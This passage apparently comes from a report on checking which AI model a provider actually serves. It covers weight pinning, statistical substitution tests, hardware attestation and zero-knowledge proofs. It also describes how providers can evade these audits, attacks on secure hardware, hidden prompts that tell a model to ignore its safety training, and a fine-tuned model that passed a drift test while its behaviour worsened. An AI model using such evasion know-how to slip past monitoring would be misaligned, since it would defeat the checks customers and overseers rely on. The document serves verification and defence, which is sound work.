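The difficulties mostly disappear when users download a model and run it themselves. They have the files, so they can compute the digest instead of asking someone else for it.

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, keeps each model in a repository that records every version. The name `main` normally leads to the newest one, so it behaves like an alias. Each version, or revision, also has an identifier that the system computes from its contents. For the very large weight files, the revision contains a small pointer file with the SHA-256 digest of the real file. A careful user can pin a model in this way:

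1. Test one revision and record its full identifier.
2. Tell the program to download that revision, not `main`.
3. Compute the SHA-256 digest of each weight file that arrives and compare it with the recorded one.
4. Stop if any digest differs.

The publisher can add a newer version at any time, but the pinned program keeps using the old one. If the publisher deletes the repository, the download fails and the user needs a saved copy. Exact pinning caused a lot of trouble in HPKP, but mistakes are easy to repair here because the user sets the pin and can change it in a minute. A model already on the user's disk also keeps working if someone else replaces a key.

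But a revision identifier has to reach the user by a trustworthy route. A signature makes this easier. The publisher lists the digests of all the model's files and signs the list with a private key. The user checks the signature, then checks the files against the list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models this way in 2025. A user who trusts the publisher's key can then accept a new model without getting its digest separately. But an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so someone who controls the download could substitute it unless the user also checks the version.

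Certificates work here in nearly their usual sense because the publisher has a private key, even though the model has none. The signature shows who published the files and that nobody has altered them since, but it gives no evidence that the model is safe.

Many people run a quantized version that a volunteer has made to fit on a laptop, rather than the files the developer released. Its digest differs from the original's, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The developer's safety results may not apply to it either, because some quantization methods change refusal rates a lot. The volunteer can publish and sign a new digest, but someone would have to run the safety tests again.

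Users who run an open model themselves choose the system prompt, the precision and any classifiers, so they can record those along with the weights. If they rent the same model from a hosting company, they lose that control. They may know the correct digest of every file but cannot tell whether the company loaded those files.

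## Detecting a substitute from its answers

Someone who rents an open model from a hosting company receives only text, but the text contains some evidence of which model wrote it. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Another model gives them different probabilities, so over many answers it favours different words. A single answer proves almost nothing, because either model could have written it. Testers therefore collect many answers and check whether the claimed model would plausibly have produced them.

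The quality of such a test depends on both its false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags an honest service, and its power, which is how often it flags a service that has substituted a model. A test that never flags any service has no false alarms, but it also misses every substitution.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a standard statistical one. Their test works as follows:

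1. The user chooses some prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. The user collects about ten answers to each prompt from the service, and another ten from a trusted copy of the model, for instance one running on their own computer.
3. A program measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
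4. It compares the similarity within each set of answers with the similarity between the two sets.
5. It shuffles the answers between the sets many times and repeats the calculation. If the real sets differ more than nearly all the shuffled ones, the test flags the service.

The distance in step 4 is the average of *k*(*a*, *a′*) plus the average of *k*(*b*, *b′*) minus twice the average of *k*(*a*, *b*), where *k* is the similarity of two answers, *a* and *a′* come from the service, and *b* and *b′* come from the trusted copy. This distance is zero on average when the same model produced both sets of answers.

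In trials with deliberately altered models, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, each advertised as one of four Llama models from Meta. It flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers were less varied than the original's, which could be due to unusual sampling settings rather than a different model.

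The measure of similarity in step 3 determines what counts as a difference. If the user only marks answers right or wrong, the test can detect a loss of accuracy but not a change of style. Comparing characters detects more, including differences nobody cares about. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried this method on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, and it flagged the service every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the method flagged the service 21% of the time.

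A pass also covers only the prompts in the test. Zhang and colleagues, who used the method in their audit of shadow APIs, warn against treating a pass as proof that the provider is serving the model it advertises.

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The user's trusted copy of the model answers the same prompt 100 times. A program scores each of the 101 answers by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens its tokens appear, then ranks the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same model, its ranks spread evenly over many prompts, so about a tenth of its answers land in the most unusual tenth. A clear departure from an even spread suggests another model. The prompts come from real conversations, so a service can't easily recognise the test.

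The rank-based test was good at detecting hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training. It had moderate success with 4-bit versions of three models, but it almost never detected 8-bit versions of two of them.

### Counting surprising answers

Both tests compare the service with one trusted copy running under known settings, but honest services vary their settings, often without documenting it. A test that treats every resulting difference as substitution flags honest companies, and raising its threshold enough to avoid this may make it miss real substitutions.

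*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, distinguishes partial substitution from an honest setting by how each affects a batch of answers. An honest setting usually makes the whole batch a little more or less surprising, while partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few that are very surprising for the claimed model.

The method measures oddness with surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave to a token. The auditor runs the claimed model over the returned answer and calculates three quantities for each token *t* at a temperature *T*: the actual surprisal *s*ₜ(*T*), the surprisal the model would have expected on average at that point, *H*ₜ(*T*), and the variance of that surprisal, σₜ²(*T*). Adding these up over the answer gives

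- S(T) = Σ (*s*ₜ(*T*) − *H*ₜ(*T*)), the excess surprisal;
- V(T) = Σ σₜ²(*T*), its variance;
- z(T) = S(T)/√V(T), the standardized score.

Suppose an answer's total expected surprisal is 120, with a variance of 100, and its total actual surprisal is 155. Then *z* = (155 − 120)/√100 = 3.5, so the answer is 3.5 standard deviations more surprising than expected from the model's own writing.

A full audit has five steps:

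1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and keeps one answer to each.
2. A program calculates *z* for every answer at each temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01.
3. It picks the temperature at which the 200 scores add up most nearly to zero. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause.
4. It counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3.
5. It flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold.

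To set the threshold, the auditor runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates 2,000 honest audits with each. For every configuration, the program finds the count that about 95% of these audits don't exceed. It uses the highest of these counts as the threshold, so that even the legitimate configuration with the highest count passes about 95% of the time.

If the scores followed a normal distribution, 200 honest answers would include an average of only 0.27 with a *z* above 3. The actual thresholds ranged from 5 to 8, because some honest settings produce far more such answers. A repetition penalty, for example, pushes the model towards words it would otherwise avoid. When the legitimate configurations left out such penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits in one setting.

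The researchers tried the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with short answers of up to 30 tokens and longer ones of up to 400. They measured false alarms on 26 real endpoints that they classed as honest. To measure power, they mixed real answers from a substitute into answers from the claimed model, at 10% of the batch.

| Claimed model and length of answers | Threshold (odd answers out of 200) | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
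|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 0.035 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 0.003 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 0.069 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. On the short answers, adapted versions of the two older tests had no power to detect the same substitutes once the researchers set the tests' thresholds to tolerate the same honest configurations.

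Some endpoints labelled "honest" in these results may not have been. The researchers classed endpoints by what the providers advertised and by a short check that the temperature setting worked. If one of the 26 had been quietly substituting a few answers and the test missed it, they would have counted that as a correct pass.

### An old release on the developer's own platform

*API-TAIL* did best when the substitute came from another model family. It detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash posing as either model in nearly every audit at a 10% rate. The method failed when the substitute was the developer's own previous release, which is the more likely fallback for a developer short of computing power.

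The researchers collected answers from Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of the claimed Qwen model, through an outside company and through the developer's own platform. On long answers, the outside company's copy gave the power of 0.69 shown in the table, while the developer's copy gave 0.00, and doubling the number of requests made no difference. Even when the old model supplied a quarter of the answers, power never rose above 0.07. On short answers, the two copies were about equally detectable, at 0.33 and 0.42.

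The two copies had the same name and presumably the same weights, so the most likely cause of the gap is the serving settings. For example, a service that samples cautiously produces fewer improbable words for the test to count. The experiment tested substitution only up to 25%, so the test might still detect a complete replacement. But in the AI case closest to silent fallback, a customer could have followed the procedure correctly and still missed the substitution.

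Quantized versions often pass too. Three of the Qwen endpoints used 4-bit weights, and the method flagged them in at most 0.3% of audits. For the 4-bit Gemma endpoints, the rate on long answers ranged from 2% to 53%. These companies had disclosed the lower precision, but a company that concealed it might well pass the same audit. A pass therefore doesn't mean that the original model's safety results apply to the one being served.

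All the tests so far also need a trusted copy of the model, and nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5 on their own hardware. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) avoids this by using a trusted endpoint as the reference. Its method, IRIS, asks for random digits or strings, because each model's attempts at random output have their own patterns. IRIS detected 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017, though only for pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough.

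IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were serving the same model, because they differed in quantization or low-level software, so a flag alone doesn't prove fraud. For a closed model, the natural trusted endpoint is the developer's own service. Comparing a reseller against it helps a customer check the reseller, but can't reveal a change that the developer has made to both services.

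### Comparing a service with its own past

A customer without a trusted copy can record how a service behaves today and look for changes later. This is trust on first use, as in HSTS. If the service was already running a substitute when the customer started recording, the substitute becomes the standard and its later answers look normal.

Running a large test every hour would be expensive, so practical methods use as little text as possible. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because the server processes each request alongside different requests from other users, so the method compares averages over many requests. It can detect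 a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

The researchers tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with open weights, where customers might expect the most stability. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the providers about changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

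Nobody confirmed what had changed, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. It also depends on log probabilities, which many providers withhold. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using only the text of the answers. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most likely token. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences determine which one the model chooses, and the answer varies from one request to the next. A very small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

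Their method, called B3IT, uses these prompts as follows:

1. It sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps five that produced more than one answer.
2. It sends each of the five 50 more times and records how often each answer appears.
3. At every later check it sends each prompt three times and compares the answers with the record.

Several prompts are necessary because three answers to the same prompt may agree by chance. When two tokens are equally likely, this happens a quarter of the time. The chance that it happens for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, so if each prompt gets the same answer all three times, the model or the system running it has very probably changed.

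The researchers searched for near-tied prompts on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one on 73–78% of the endpoints, depending on how hard they looked. They had earlier monitored 53 endpoints from a different set for 23 days, and eight of them showed a lasting change. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

Together AI publicly explained one of the eight changes. Its changelog recorded on 29 January that the company was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The method had therefore independently detected a real retirement redirect. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other companies around the time that Together AI redirected its own version to DeepSeek-V3.1, but those companies may have changed something else.

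Customers of the leading models may not be able to use B3IT in this form. The researchers chose inexpensive endpoints, and the method requires a temperature setting, which Anthropic and Google are phasing out. It also requires access to the first token the model writes, so the search failed on two OpenAI models on Amazon's platform whose reasoning was hidden.

### What a determined provider can do

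These tests are most useful against a provider that is careless or doesn't expect anyone to check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked at providers that try to avoid detection, and found that each kind of test has an answer:

- **A small change.** Classifiers that tried to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The same type of classifier is about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart.
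- **Partial substitution.** When a quantized version supplied 20% of the answers, Model Equality Testing flagged the service only about as often as it would flag an honest one.
- **Recognising the test.** A provider can send known benchmark questions to the real model and everything else to the cheaper one.
- **Withholding information.** A provider can stop returning log probabilities or decline to disclose its temperature, which leaves customers with an innocent explanation for a poor result.

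Checking whether a service's answers exactly match those from a trusted copy of the model can wrongly flag an honest provider. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness turned off and ran the same models themselves. No service's full set of answers exactly matched their own, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

Zhu and colleagues and *API-TAIL* use ordinary prompts because they make a test harder for the provider to recognise. IRIS and B3IT are easier to recognise, since few customers send the same one-token prompt every hour. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Such a provider could send the substitute's answers only when it expects them to pass the test.

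A company that falls back to another model when demand is high has no reason to evade detection tests, so limited statistical power is a bigger obstacle to detecting this kind of substitution than deliberate evasion.

### Rare and selective routing

A test's power to detect a substitute model falls quickly as the service sends fewer requests to it. If the service diverts a random share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* test requests all miss the substitute is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

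| Share of requests affected | Chance that 200 requests all miss it | Requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Less than one in a billion | 29 |
| 1% | 13% | 299 |
| 0.03%, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's hidden safeguard | 94% | About 10,000 |

Zhang, Zhang and Qin found that halving the share of requests diverted to a substitute model roughly doubles the cost of an audit, provided that some of the substitute's answers are clearly recognisable.

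Receiving a substituted answer isn't enough to detect the substitution, because the auditor doesn't know which answer came from the substitute. At a rate of 0.03%, 10,000 requests would include about three substituted answers. If *API-TAIL*'s scores followed a normal distribution, about 13 or 14 honest answers in the same batch would have a *z* above 3 by chance. That number would typically vary by three or four between batches, so three extra high scores wouldn't stand out. Even if every substituted answer scored above 3, the auditor would need about 60,000 requests for the extra answers to amount to two standard deviations. Honest services produce more odd answers than a normal distribution predicts, so the number of requests needed is probably higher.

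These figures apply if the service diverts requests at random. If it chooses them by topic, a larger test may not help. Fable 5's hidden safeguard, for example, applied to work on building large language models, so an auditor who sent a million questions about history, cooking and tax would never have triggered it.

An auditor who knows which topic triggers the substitution needs far fewer requests. If a service diverts half of all questions about training language models to a substitute, the chance that five such questions all miss it is only about 3%. Anthropic had described this topic in Fable 5's system card, so its customers could have run a test with questions about it. Without such a disclosure, an auditor has to guess which topics trigger the substitution and cannot know when the list is complete.

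### A changed model and a lost safety property

All these methods test whether the model has changed, but a customer who relied on a safety claim needs to know whether the claimed property still holds. A new model may refuse more harmful requests than the old one, and an unchanged model may become less safe if the provider removes a classifier.

*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the difference between two versions of a system as the share of requests on which they produce different types of outcome, such as answering or refusing. This is *D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)], where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome version *t* produces for request *x*. If the old version refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and the new one refuses those 60 and 30 more, *D* is 0.3 although the system has become safer. *RADE* therefore treats a difference as a reason to inspect the requests involved. It also notes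 that *D* misses changes within the answers when both versions answer.

A test of the property itself has to separate real change from noise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked unchanged models the same questions twice. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence for itself, the two sets of results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to see how large a change the test could detect.

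With reasoning turned on, the test could reliably detect a change of about 3 points on the self-interest questions. On harmful requests, where it had only 35 questions, it could detect changes of 11 to 23 points. That would be enough to notice a gap as large as the 32.5 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's jailbreak evaluations. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions, so detecting a 3-point change in refusals would take roughly 500 to 2,000 questions.

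Kaplan also found that one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, could pass the test while its underlying behaviour had deteriorated. With reasoning turned on, a version whose training examples were three-quarters harmful did almost as well on the self-interest questions as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning turned off, the same weights gave the desired answer 30 points less often. A safety test therefore has to use the same reasoning setting as the customer's program. This matters for customers of the retired Grok models, whose requests now go to Grok 4.3 with low reasoning effort.

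A customer could combine the two kinds of test by running a cheap monitor every hour and a long safety test whenever the monitor reports a change. This would work reasonably well for new weights or a different precision, which affect almost every answer. It would miss a change like the new cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July, because a monitor that sends only the letter "x" never triggers it. To catch such changes, the customer would also have to run the safety test on a schedule and include requests close to the classifier's limits.

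## Proving which model ran, and tying it to a safety test

Testing a service's answers only lets the customer estimate which model wrote them. With attestation, the machine that runs the model signs a statement of what it has loaded, and the customer's software checks that statement before sending a question. The operator of an ordinary server could make it sign anything, so attestation relies on a processor with a signing key that the operator isn't supposed to be able to read.

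### How a client checks a running model

The processor sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area whose memory it encrypts and isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example uses a model through a cloud platform, and the model's developer has published the digest of its weights. The check could run as follows:

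1. The hospital's software sends the platform a fresh random value, called a nonce.
2. The processor hashes the program that it has loaded into the TEE. This hash is the measurement.
3. The program hashes the weight files and creates a new key pair for encrypted connections.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the weights digest, the new public key and the nonce.
5. The hospital's software checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement and digest match the expected values.
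6. If everything matches, it sends the question over a connection that only the program inside the TEE can decrypt. If anything differs, it stops.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) write the basic statement as σ = Sign(Hash(*code*), *nonce*). The nonce prevents the platform from replaying a statement it saved last month, when it was still running the right model. The hospital can trust the digest of the weights only because it has already checked the program that computed the digest. That program's code, or at least a copy of the finished program, therefore has to be public.

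In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tried these checks on a software emulation of a security chip. A genuine, fresh statement passed. The check failed when Sokolov changed the stand-in for the model's digest, replayed an old statement, or attached a different result to a valid statement. Because the chip was emulated, the experiment tested the protocol but not the hardware.

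For a running model, attestation is the closest equivalent to a website's certificate. The processor holds the private key, rather than the model, and the encrypted connection ends inside the TEE. The hospital can therefore link the answer it receives to the digest it checked, even though the platform owns the machine.

A provider could instead sign its answers with an ordinary key, which would cost less. *AEX* (2026) describes signed receipts that can expose a relay that rewrites requests, but the receipts don't prove which weights ran or whether the service added a hidden prompt.

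With attestation, the hospital has to trust the chip maker instead, both to isolate the TEE properly and to vouch only for genuine chips. It also has to trust whoever published the expected values. If the weights are secret, the hospital can't compute the digest itself and learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE" (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*). To find out whether what is running is safe, it needs a safety test result for the same digest.

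### Attestable Audits: from a test to an answer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage design for supplying that result when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test. Both have good reason for secrecy, since a competitor could copy the weights and the developer could train a model to pass the test.

**Preparation** is optional. The developer loads the full model into a TEE, which makes a smaller, quantized version. The processor signs a statement containing the digests of both models, so others can check that the quantized model came from the full one.

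**The audit** ties a model to a result:

1. The developer and the auditor each check that a TEE is running the agreed public program.
2. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test's code and data.
3. The program runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops the model or the test code from tampering with anything else.
4. The processor signs a statement linking the digest of the model and the digest of the test to the result, *R*.
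5. The TEE publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.

**Use** ties a later answer to that audit. A new TEE downloads the audit statement, loads the model and computes its digest. If the digest differs from the audited one, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise, it answers the user's prompt *p* with an output *x*, and the processor signs a statement covering the model's digest, *p*, *x* and *R*. The user can compare the signed statement with the public log, or show it to a regulator later if the audited model gave a harmful answer.

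The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves cannot use graphics processors (GPUs), so the team quantized the model to four bits and ran it on an ordinary processor. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarize), and ToxicChat (real user messages). For comparison, they ran the same tests without an enclave and on a GPU.

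| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

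The enclave slowed the model by only about 10% compared with the same number of unprotected cores. It cost 2.2 times as much mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. The lack of a GPU raised the cost far more. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times matches the run on four cores without an enclave.

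This overhead is tolerable for the audit. Testing a model on a million tokens would cost $58, which the developer would pay once per version. But the user's answers also have to come from a TEE, and at 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes almost three minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

The preparation stage has a weakness that faster hardware won't fix. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the quantized model and then serve the full one, with the signed link between them as evidence that the audit is a valid approximation. The link proves only that the smaller model was derived from the full one, so the two may still refuse different requests. The rate of toxic answers stayed between 2.0% and 2.4% across the three precisions they compared, but some other quantization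 methods change refusal rates far more. A cautious client would accept only the digest of the model that the auditor tested.

### What protection costs on a GPU

In a more practical setup, Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100, a GPU that can extend a TEE to its own memory, and compared the model's speed with the protection on and off.

| | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Loss |
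|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

A provider earns its money from the total number of tokens it serves on a busy machine, and that total fell by less than 3%. Users would hardly notice an extra 11 milliseconds. Signing adds even less overhead. In 2026, Duddu and He ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights on protected hardware. Hashing the weights took about a minute at startup, and the hardware's signatures then added at most 0.13% to the time for each answer in their question-answering test.

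A busy service can reduce this further by sharing one signature among many customers. Suppose four customers, A to D, each get an answer. The program hashes each customer's question and answer into a short code, giving *L*ᴀ, *L*ʙ, *L*ᴄ and *L*ᴅ, and combines them:

*root* = Hash(Hash(*L*ᴀ, *L*ʙ), Hash(*L*ᴄ, *L*ᴅ))

The processor signs only the root. Customer C receives *L*ᴅ and Hash(*L*ᴀ, *L*ʙ), combines them with *L*ᴄ to recompute the root, and checks the signature, without learning what anyone else asked.

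Overhead is therefore no longer a strong objection for small models. It is harder to judge for large ones, because both sets of measurements come from small models on a single GPU. The largest models need several GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that protection did not yet extend across more than one. Providers also have to install suitable hardware and agree to issue the statements, which Cai and colleagues consider a bigger obstacle than speed.

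### Covering the prompt and the safety filter

Duddu and He cover more of the serving configuration than a weights digest does, by linking several signed statements. If σ_model is the signed digest of the weights and σ_input is the signed digest of the user's data, the statement for an answer is

σ_answer = Sign(Hash(*system prompt*, σ_input, σ_model, *output*), *nonce*).

A second model, the monitor, then checks the output, and the processor signs that step too:

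σ_monitor = Sign(Hash(*monitor*, σ_answer, *verdict*), *nonce*).

Duddu and He's monitor looks for private information that the answer shouldn't reveal, but a safety classifier could fit into the same chain. If a provider removed the classifier, answers would arrive without a valid σ_monitor, and the client could refuse them. A pin on the weights alone wouldn't detect that removal. The classifier would add a substantial delay, though. In their tests, the monitor took 8.6 seconds to check an answer that the main model had written in two or three.

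The system prompt can stay secret, because only its hash appears in the statement. But the customer needs an expected hash to compare it with, so the provider has to publish one and update it whenever the prompt changes.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes a broader statement that would cover the time, the weights, the serving code, the sampling settings and any rules that filter the output or alter the model's internal signals. Rules that alter internal signals would include steering vectors like those in Fable 5's hidden safeguard. The provider would sign each change to the rules and record it in a log that nobody can secretly edit. Independent reviewers would then compare the rules with what the provider had promised. A customer who saw only digests would know that something had changed on a certain date, but a reviewer with access to the rules could find out that the model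 had become worse at one subject.

A prototype in *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) records some of this information. When training ends, the developer signs the weights digest and enters it in a public log with the model's version and the version of its "alignment policy". Before loading the model, the server compares the files with the log and stops if they don't match. This would prevent an honest company from loading the wrong file by mistake. Customers could rely on the check only if the program that performs it also ran in a TEE, because a dishonest operator could otherwise delete it.

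### Who publishes the expected values

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing already answer AI requests on protected hardware, mainly to prevent the company from reading what users send. This purpose affects what they need to publish, because a privacy promise depends mostly on the software that handles a request and decides where the data goes. A safety claim also depends on the model's weights and the filters. If a public log listed only software, a company could replace the model and every entry in the log would still be correct.

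Schnabl and colleagues cite Apple's service as a precedent for letting outsiders rebuild and inspect the software environment. This is valuable for privacy, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could connect the running weights and safety filters to a particular test. Google's service checks its machines against "internal reference values", according to a technical brief quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That check can keep an unapproved machine out of the service, but an outsider without the values can't repeat it.

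A Microsoft service comes closer to what a safety claim needs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes Azure's Confidential AI Inferencing as having a publicly verifiable policy that names the approved versions of the model, the runtime software and the system prompt. A client could in principle store that policy and refuse anything outside it. Many other deployments measure only the software that starts the machine. Sokolov points out that attesting a model version takes extra engineering, which not every operator has done.

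For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one digest and checking that the digest never changes. This is trust on first use again, so whoever checks has to take the first digest on trust.

Imamura's design deals with a developer who might publish false values. An open-source audit program runs inside a TEE, tests the secret weights and issues a signed certificate with their digest and score. When a client connects to a service, it compares the digest in the service's attestation with the one on the certificate. The client no longer has to trust the developer's claim that the model being served earned that score, but it still has to trust the audit program and the chip. Imamura's prototype only scanned a Python script for security flaws, so the version for language models remains a design.

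*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about attestation. Users of the leading models currently have to trust a third party about where a model came from. Attestation could allow that party to be someone other than the developer, but someone would still have to vouch for the measurements, and the hardware would have to resist attack.

### When the protected hardware fails

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in TEEs. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or memory activity, and others interfere with the memory itself. Imamura cites a 2026 study, TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from current processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge a statement about any model.

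That attack requires physical access to the machine. In an AI service, the customer may distrust the provider, which often has that access because it owns the building. Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the machines that issue audit certificates. This works if the customer distrusts the developer, but it doesn't help the hospital that distrusts the cloud platform itself.

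Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers and letting each customer choose which manufacturer to trust. An attacker would then have to break every manufacturer's system to deceive everyone. But the developer would have to load its secret weights into all of them, and a break in any one could leak the weights.

Chip makers can fix some flaws with an update and then withdraw their approval of the older version. This invalidates every audit certificate from the old version, so the auditor has to rerun the tests even though the model hasn't changed. In the meantime, a client that refuses expired certificates could lose access to a good model, much as visitors lose access to a website when its certificate lapses.

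Even so, attestation makes cheating much harder. Today, a reseller can pass off a small model as a famous one just by typing a false label. With attestation, it would have to attack a processor or find customers who don't check. A provider that falls back to an older model when demand is high would be even less likely to break into its own chips to hide the switch.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

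Cryptography can let a customer verify which model ran without trusting the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that works like a digest. For each answer, it produces a proof that the committed model gave that answer to that prompt. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. Proofs that reveal nothing about the weights are called zero-knowledge proofs.

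Such proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests in which *zkLLM*, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-weight model. A major recent advance is FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced on 2 November. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it can prove 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model, on a single H100. At that rate, a 1,000-token exchange takes about nine seconds to prove.

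*Sable* (2026) compares systems by the time they take per weight and token, counting only the weights each token uses. The figure is 0.56 trillionths of a second for FlashProve and 30.2 trillionths for *zkLLM*, though *zkLLM* ran on an older GPU. *Sable*'s own system is about as fast as FlashProve on a 32-billion-weight model, but it doesn't yet hide the weights. For longer tasks, *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a whole run of a coding assistant in 99.7 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds.

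Producing these proofs still takes much more GPU time than running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary deployment takes to read the same tokens. A protected GPU costs a few per cent more than an ordinary one, so a provider with thousands of busy GPUs would choose attestation unless it or its customers distrusted the chip maker.

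Song also objects that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while real services use floating-point numbers. The two versions sometimes choose different words, and then an honest provider can't prove its answer. If the provider served the whole-number version instead, its safety results would need checking again, as after any other change of precision.

FlashProve-Next is Song's attempt to prove what a service runs, including the hidden system prompt and the rule for picking words. To save work, it checks a random sample of the computation. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the words, and still pass. Song argues that the check still catches realistic cheating, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes the whole computation wrong. Lowering the share that could go undetected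 to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work.

Replacing half the words is a serious loophole for a safety claim, because a few words can turn a refusal into instructions. The basic proof also doesn't cover external classifiers, so the provider would have to commit to each one separately. The prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

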